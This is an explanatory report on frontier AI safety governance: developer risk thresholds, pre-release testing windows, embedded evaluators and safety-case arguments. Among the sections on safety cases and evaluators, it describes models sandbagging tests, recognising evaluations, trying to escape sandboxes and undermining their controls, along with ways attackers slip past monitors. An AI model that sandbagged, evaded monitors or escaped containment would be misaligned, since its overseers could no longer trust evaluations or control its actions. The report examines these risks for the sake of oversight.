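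Meta's thresholds depended on how much a model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic scenario, such as a biological attack. If a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company promised to stop development. However, METR did not find a concrete timetable for testing in Meta's policy. If the company tested late, development could continue long after a model had passed the threshold.

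xAI had the opposite problem. Its draft of February 2025 included measurable thresholds, based on scores in standard tests, and a schedule for evaluation. But METR found no conditions in it for halting either release or development, and no arrangements for oversight. If a model failed, xAI would have to decide what to do next without a rule. All three policies date from early 2025, and the companies have been free to change them since.

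### When a safeguard depends on rivals

Under the "Marginal risk" section of its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release happened, judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

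Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release. The framework does not attach the same four conditions to this judgement, so a rival's careless release could influence a decision at OpenAI without the company announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

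The definition of a threshold can have a similar effect. Meta's 2025 test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model arguably doesn't meet that test if a competitor's model already offers the same help, so each release makes the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that later releases don't change. Anthropic's weapons threshold likewise used the online resources of 2023.

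The argument for taking rivals into account is that a pause by one company may achieve very little. If criminals can get the same help from another company's model, strict filters at OpenAI inconvenience legitimate researchers without stopping the criminals. A careful company that stops work may also lose its lead, customers, income and influence over the rest of the industry to a less careful one. A rigid promise to stop could therefore lead to more dangerous frontier models than a flexible promise would.

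This reasoning fits misuse by customers, who can switch to a rival's product, much better than it fits accidents inside a company. If a model breaks out of its developer's systems, a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the damage. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers every safeguard in the affected area, including those against misbehaviour by the model itself.

The main objection is that each developer can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose companies A and C each block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and company B releases an equally capable model that blocks 60. Under OpenAI's rule, A and C could each lower their figure to 70, because that is still more protective than B. There would then be three models that are easy to misuse instead of one, and an attacker whom B bans could move to A.

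OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival limits this decline, but the least careful company sets the limit. However, if all companies followed the clause honestly, none could start the decline, because each would first need to see a weaker rival. It would have to start with a developer outside the arrangement or a mistaken judgement about one inside it. Such mistakes are quite likely, since companies often know little about each other's safeguards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

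Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. If every developer agreed to pause only when it had a significant lead, a clear leader might have to stop, but nobody would have to in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut testing short. To prevent this, they would need a rule that applied to all of them at the same capability level.

### From release towards training

Developers recognized before 2026 that training could be dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 pledge covered training, and OpenAI's first framework barred further development of a model that still scored above "high" after safeguards. But these requirements to stop applied to models more dangerous than any that existed. In April 2025 OpenAI still believed that its models were too limited to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity even without safeguards, so the important decisions came shortly before release.

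OpenAI's 2025 framework began to move the requirement for evidence from the end of development into training. It required tests of some agents that OpenAI planned to use only internally, if they were substantially more capable than earlier ones. For a model still in development, the company would choose a suitable point for testing only if it foresaw severe risk before release. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation during training, and in November it described reviews before a model could leave the research environment.

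Anthropic had made its promise to pause depend on its lead over competitors. By the end of November its chief executive was asking Congress to require checks before training, which would bind competitors too. On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal for shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they built systems beyond each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards would also keep companies from falling behind because they put safety first.

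Such a rule would work only if companies agreed on a threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A model could learn to carry out a cyberattack through step-by-step reasoning without crossing a perplexity threshold, and only the other evaluations could then trigger a stop. OpenAI has also left open who would enforce the limits.

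## How long are models tested before release, and by whom?

External evaluators usually join near the end of a developer's own testing. In the cases disclosed since late 2024, they had between three working days and about three weeks for testing, compared with the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice.

The evaluators include government bodies such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, and nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, studies whether models secretly work against their developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and hack.

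### Disclosed testing windows

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports. The last column converts the figures to approximate working days and compares them with the European norm.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Disclosed time | Working days (share of 20) |
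| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 (25%) |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks | 15 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Under 5 (under 25%) |
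| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 (30%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 (15%) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 (30%) |

An AI model did the research for this compilation and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures deserve some caution. METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which would agree if OpenAI counted working days. GPT-5 came closest to the norm, since METR first got access four weeks before release, but the evaluation took three weeks and it is unclear whether METR kept access until the launch.

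The compilation ends with GPT-5.5, so it has no figures for Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. METR assessed two of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, in partnership with their developers, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list doesn't give the length of either assessment.

Evaluators also don't always test the model the public gets. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of o3 received both early versions and the final candidates for launch.

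### Three days instead of twenty

AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the European norm of 20. To give AISI all 20 before the release on 5 February 2026, Anthropic would have had to hand over a version by 8 January. The earliest handover miclchen records was on Saturday 24 January, when Apollo Research received a first version. If Anthropic had nothing suitable to share before then, 20 working days of testing would have lasted until 20 February and delayed the launch by about two weeks.

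Twenty working days is a long delay in a fast-moving market, since four weeks is more than half of the 49-day median gap between a leading laboratory's releases in early 2026. Sharing versions earlier would reduce the delay, but the model may still change before release.

The short window did not necessarily breach the code, which calls 20 working days appropriate for "most" serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, also uses 20 working days, but for substantially new systems. A company can reasonably argue that a modest update needs less time, but three days is harder to justify for a new flagship model, particularly if the evaluator needs new tests for it.

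### What evaluators do with the time

An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do at its best. The first step is elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts until the model's results stop improving. Without it, the evaluator might conclude that a model cannot break into a server when it only lacked the right software. The evaluator then runs each task in a set many times, because a model's performance varies between attempts.

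Staff also read the transcripts, which record the model's steps. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refused or because the task was broken, and it may succeed by cheating. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that seeing the model's written reasoning helps testers tell a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit on ability.

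Charnock and colleagues note that longer testing windows allow evaluators to design tests for a particular model and to repeat, adapt and debug them. Evaluators with little time probably drop this work first, since they can nearly always run a ready-made set of tasks and report the score.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. It received a second version of the model on 26 January, ten days before the launch, and has indicated that it had less time for testing than the dates suggest. Giving no assessment was more useful than a hasty all-clear would have been, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's conclusions on its safety.

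Repeating a test matters most when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 100, an evaluator who runs the test 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99 to the power of 20). With 300 runs, the chance falls to 5%. Evaluators therefore need enough computing power and a high usage limit, as well as enough time.

Testing also depends on how much access evaluators have to the model. With "black-box" access, they can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access reveals all of them and allows evaluators to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but that a large jump in capability may require white-box access. Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone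 steal the model.

### Dependence on developers

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage, so they could not run large evaluations before launch.

Harder tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Even a well-funded tester with plenty of time may struggle to measure the most dangerous abilities of a model that passes all the older tests.

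Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the windows are short and access is limited because testers depend on companies to lend out their models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that access is at the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. Companies also often decline to promise not to train on the evaluation data. If they do, a later model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

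METR tries to protect its independence by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access to the models and free use of them, both of which an evaluator could lose by being critical.

Developers may also review a report before the public sees it. METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts to its GPT-5 report included some of the model's reasoning and details of an interim report that METR gave OpenAI six days before the launch. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, a claim readers could not check without seeing the missing material. He also said the report was not meant as a robust form of formal oversight.

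### Late and missing reports

Developers have sometimes published their safety reports late or not at all. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. A year earlier, OpenAI had more than 100 outsiders test GPT-4o. The testing was unusually long, running from early March 2024 to late June, but about the last six weeks came after OpenAI had released the model to customers.

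Timely reports have since become more common, at least for some models. METR's assessments of GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 each appeared on the day the model launched. OpenAI's latest releases in November 2026, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, also came with a model card, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions reviewing in *AI #196*. A large developer that omitted its report would now risk a penalty under California's law as well as criticism.

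Some important checks still happen after launch. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, using a version of the report dated six days after the model's release. It published the review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. A late review can still reveal a mistake and influence the next release, but it cannot inform the decision to launch the model it covers.

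### Are the windows shrinking?

The published figures don't show whether testing periods are getting longer or shorter. METR had about a week to test GPT-4.5, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an update to the same line of models. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from less than a week to eight days, then to three working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with METR's three weeks with GPT-5, because the two organisations test for different things.

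Developers also choose what to disclose. As miclchen points out, many models had external tests of unknown length, so the table may not represent the industry. The undisclosed testing periods could be shorter than the published ones, although Anthropic did publish an unflattering figure, AISI's three days.

A model with a short final testing window may have been tested for months during development, and evaluators can apply what they learned from the previous model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat this periodically instead of waiting for releases.

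This makes the last week before a launch less important. But a developer's internal tests are not independent, and METR needed the companies' approval to publish their private information. The July accounts suggest that testing windows shrank for some testers in 2026. It is unknown whether they shrank across the industry, because developers don't have to disclose them in a common form.

### Evaluators inside the companies

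Embedded evaluators are meant to catch problems that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

According to GovAI, METR ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. An outsider with access only to the model could not have looked for them in the same way.

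The second trial was an investigation at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, first got two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the infrastructure. They also had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

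In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. Anthropic had begun embedding evaluators by 15 October. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove limited material, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

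METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess, but this rule doesn't let evaluators in the lowest tier publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission.

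OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
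| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run at first, with access agreed with OpenAI |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The arrangements still give outsiders a view of training and internal use that they rarely had before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.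 Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

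The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce, one of the four assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomes the assessments because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to act. He thinks Anthropic hasn't fully kept its promise either, as both companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic has still come much closer, at least with METR.

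GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It also says evaluators should get any access they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI turned down. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details.

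Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings. Transluce can tell the committee, but not the public, if it discovers that a model used only inside OpenAI deceives its developers.

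## What is a safety case, and what must it show?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument is written down so that other people can check it. If an evaluator reports that a model solved nine of 50 hacking problems, for example, the developer needs such an argument, as well as the score, to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

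### The parts of a safety case

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies too little reason to examine a system as a whole, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Safety cases emerged as an alternative and are now common in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer typically writes one before a major decision, and a reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-makers. The system is presumed unsafe unless the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

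A safety case has five parts:

- The objective states how safe is safe enough.
- Claims divide the objective into smaller statements, until each is specific enough to check.
- Arguments explain why the smaller claims, if true, support the larger ones.
- Evidence, such as test results or expert opinion, supports the smallest claims.
- The stated setting specifies who can use the system, with which safeguards and for how long.

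A safety case holds only in its stated setting. If a developer has shown that a model is safe behind its own filters, it needs a new case before it publishes the weights.

Researchers disagree about whether the objective should be a number. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a risk below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% over the whole period of use as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If that period were a year, this limit would be 10,000 times as high as the one in Buhl and colleagues' example. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) avoids numbers because nobody can yet reliably turn a test score into a probability of disaster. That leaves the developer and the reviewer free to disagree about what "unacceptable" means.

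### The inability argument

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues break it into six claims:

1. A "red team", whose members think like attackers, has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are practice problems that any model capable of carrying out those plans could solve.
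3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training aimed at them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period that the case covers.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans, compared with real users and the model.

Clymer and colleagues consider the last claim hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. For example, users may build better software around the model than the red team did. The developer can either argue that such software will improve only slightly or track its progress and reassess the model.

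All six claims have to be true. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 74% (0.95⁶). If any claim is false, the developer can no longer rely on the argument to rule out a catastrophe, though the model won't necessarily cause one.

### A worked cyber example

Goemans and colleagues apply this reasoning to hacking. A developer starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. It tests the easiest serious attacks first, on the theory that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. (This is less certain for AI than for people, because a model can be good at some difficult tasks and bad at easier ones.)

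Suppose a company worries that its new model could help someone with technical skills but no hacking experience break into a water utility's control system. For its proxy tasks, it uses 50 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. In trials where participants can use only internet search, people without hacking experience solve four of the 50 on average, and apprentice security specialists solve 20. The company sets its limit at 15 to be cautious.

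The model solves nine tasks. Earlier models came to solve up to four more in the year after release, as users found better prompts and tools, so the company expects this one to reach 13 at most. The company concludes that for the next year the model cannot raise a beginner to the level of an apprentice.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company chose the right attack to study | Outside experts review the choice | Governments keep an easier method secret |
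| The tasks resemble the real attack | Specialists compare them with past break-ins | The company chose tasks that its model does badly |
| A score below 15 means little real help | Trials with beginners and apprentices | Volunteers try less hard than criminals |
| Testing drew out the model's full ability | Testers tried new tools, prompts and training until the score stopped rising | Testers ran out of time, or the model held back |
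| The model will stay below 15 for a year | Earlier models gained up to four tasks | A new technique adds six or more |

Now suppose the testers had only three days. The model solved five tasks on the first day, seven on the second and nine on the third, as the testers improved its tools. With three more weeks of testing, it would have solved 18. The reported score of nine is accurate, and the tasks and the limit may be sensible, but the fourth claim is false. The fifth claim fails too, because the company added its margin to nine instead of 18. A reader who sees only the final score cannot detect the mistake. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to document how they tried to draw out the model's abilities and to let independent reviewers read the transcripts.

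The fourth claim also fails if the model can solve 18 tasks but recognises that it is being tested and deliberately fails nine of them, which researchers call sandbagging. More time may not help, because the score could stay at nine whatever prompts and tools the testers try. The testers would then wrongly conclude that they had found the model's limit.

One remedy is to train the model on worked solutions to similar problems, which makes it much harder for the model to deliberately score low. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't solve such problems, at least with the methods in the solutions. But the model might still be able to use another method, and a hostile government might have better training examples than the testers. An external evaluator with black-box access cannot train the model this way.

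In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on tests. A model can also recognise a test and still do its best. But developers now have to check for sandbagging, and OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines call for tracking how often models recognise tests.

The size of the margin depends on how the developer releases the model. Buhl and colleagues' illustration allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, plus extra training with a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. An open-weight release is permanent, so the first case has to cover progress much further into the future.

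Developers cannot write proxy tasks for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. They acknowledge that an attack might do its damage before anyone notices, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

### The safeguards argument

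If the next model solves 30 of the 50 tasks, the company can no longer claim that the model is harmless. It can instead argue that its safeguards will stop people from using this ability. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. The structure is similar, but the red team now attacks the model and its safeguards together. The argument assumes that some users, and perhaps the model, will try the best strategy they have.

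The company now needs evidence about how often its monitors catch an attack, how fast staff respond and how easily a banned user can return. Suppose an attack on the water company takes 40 requests, spread evenly over four hours, and a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each one. It has a 13% chance of missing all 40. But if staff need an hour to close the account, only flags on the first 30 requests come in time, and the attacker succeeds 21% of the time. If the same person can open ten accounts and try once with each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 91%. Identity checks could therefore reduce the risk more than a slightly better monitor would.

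This calculation treats every request as a separate chance of detection, which is optimistic. An attacker who finds wording that the monitor misses can reuse it throughout the attack. So the company must also show how long skilled attackers need to find such a weakness and how quickly it can repair one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some figures of this kind for the company's own research systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The response times are targets, and OpenAI took much longer to stop the job in the 20 September incident.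 A safety case would need response times from real incidents or drills.

OpenAI said in November that it also tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These tests provide useful evidence for a safeguards argument if the models use their full abilities.

A developer may also argue that it can monitor a model's reasoning and actions well enough to catch a dangerous plan in time. Or it may argue that a model is trustworthy, meaning the model could do serious harm but consistently behaves as its developers intend.

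### When inability arguments run out

An inability argument can fail before a model becomes dangerous. In the example, a model that solved 12 tasks would be below the limit of 15, but adding the margin of four would bring its score to 16. The company would then lack a case for release, even though nobody had shown that the model could help a beginner carry out an attack.

OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. In a safety case, the developer must either prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability or give another argument that the model is safe.

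A company may still be able to use an inability argument for other risks. A model that is excellent at hacking might be unable to help much with nuclear weapons, so one safety case could combine several kinds of argument.

Buhl and colleagues expected developers of more dangerous models to argue either that their safeguards worked or that a model would not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. They also warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably. Clymer and colleagues predicted a longer sequence, in which developers would argue first that a model was unable to cause a catastrophe, then that control measures would prevent one, and then that the model could be trusted not to cause one. They thought people might eventually have to rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. They rated 16 possible arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence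 they could give and how well they would work for very powerful models, and none got full marks on all three.

Safeguards arguments may also weaken as models improve. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. OpenAI therefore wants the criteria for the first of the shared capability thresholds it proposed on 30 November to focus on whether developers can still monitor their models.

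### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most early work on safety cases was about release. OpenAI applied the idea to training in its guidelines of 28 September 2026, which set out what the safety documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run should contain. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

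The documentation should cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that loses marks for a bad plan may learn to hide the plan instead of abandoning it. OpenAI also wants records of the model's actions that nobody, including the model, can alter.

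A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review a safety case. Another team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

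An approved run could still be paused. If staff fail to acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan to pause all affected runs at once. After a serious misalignment incident, it should investigate the cause and publish what it finds.

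OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It wants safety documentation now, but acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. In November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said its new requirements were slowing releases, but this doesn't mean its cases had reached the standard it was aiming for.

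Most of the guidelines describe steps to take. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, so a team that followed every step would still have to show that the remaining risk was low enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the full guidelines would be a great improvement, but that even a company that fulfilled all of them would not have a sufficient case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to both the board and technical staff, and count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

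### System cards and risk reports

A system card normally contains part of a safety case because, as Goemans and colleagues observe, its test results often amount to an implicit inability argument. To turn the card into a complete case, the developer would have to explain why its thresholds are appropriate, why its tests would have revealed a dangerous ability and why the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also have to finish the argument before deciding to release the model.

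Anthropic has come closer, with a requirement that amounts to a safety case but uses a different term. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, quotes Anthropic's requirement to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue aims of their own. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

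Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a safety case for one type of risk in that it addresses an outcome, not just a test score, and METR reviewed its reasoning. But METR's review came too late to affect the release. Readers can judge Anthropic's reasoning from its Risk Reports, but because the company dropped its pledge to pause, a weak report doesn't necessarily stop a model.

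### Who judges the case?

A developer that judges its own safety case has strong reasons to find it sufficient. It may have spent heavily on the model, and competitors may be about to release theirs. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure to release a model could lead evaluators to choose tasks that it does badly. At OpenAI, everyone who holds one of the new vetoes works for the company.

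Safety cases have attracted similar criticism in other industries. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Supporters reply that an explicit argument is easier to attack than an unexplained decision. In the cyber example, a reviewer could ask how the score changed from day to day and find that the testers had stopped too soon. For this to work, the company must show the case to an impartial reviewer, but it doesn't have to be impartial itself.

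Another reply is to appoint someone to argue against the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read this "risk case" alongside the safety case, much as a court hears both sides. OpenAI's written dissent does something similar, but whoever writes it is a colleague of the people who want to train the model and may hesitate to be blunt.

This concern became more serious when the company dismissed three safety researchers within about a week of the guidelines' publication. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after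 ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a written dissent is less useful when its author fears the consequences.

Outside review deals with the objection more directly. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking a safety case after approving it and withdraw certification if new evidence undermines it. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no such power, but the company describes their work as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine and that could form part of a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if Apollo finds one of these claims false, OpenAI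 will still decide whether to continue training.

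## Which dangerous capabilities have been released first?

In mid-2025, developers released models that might help people make biological weapons. Models with serious hacking ability followed in 2026. The table lists the first models that Anthropic and OpenAI treated as having these capabilities. The last row covers a capability that Anthropic says its models still lack.

| Capability | First model treated as having it | Date | Argument for release | Access |
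| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with basic science training to make weapons (Anthropic's ASL-3) | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Precaution, plus safeguards | General, with filters |
| Helping novices to make known biological or chemical weapons (OpenAI's High) | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Precaution, plus safeguards | General, with filters |
| Automating cyberattacks or the search for flaws (OpenAI's High) | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Precaution, plus safeguards | Paying ChatGPT users, with full developer access delayed |
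| Advanced hacking (no formal threshold at Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Safeguards, mainly the choice of users | Selected users only |
| Attacking well-defended systems without human help (OpenAI's Critical) | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Safeguards | General, with advanced hacking reserved for vetted users |
| Developing new chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic's CB-2) | None | As of September 2026 | Inability | General, with protections against misuse for known weapons |

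A precautionary label means that the developer could not rule out the capability. Before releasing a model with that label, the developer still has to show that its safeguards are adequate. The first three releases therefore depended on safeguards as much as Astra's did.

The order of the labels only approximates the order of the dangers, because thresholds differ between companies and between risks. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can help a beginner, but in cybersecurity it must automate much of an attacker's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the areas tested under the company's safety policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment. Hacking isn't on that list, so an Anthropic model could become excellent at hacking without crossing any threshold.

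### Biological weapons

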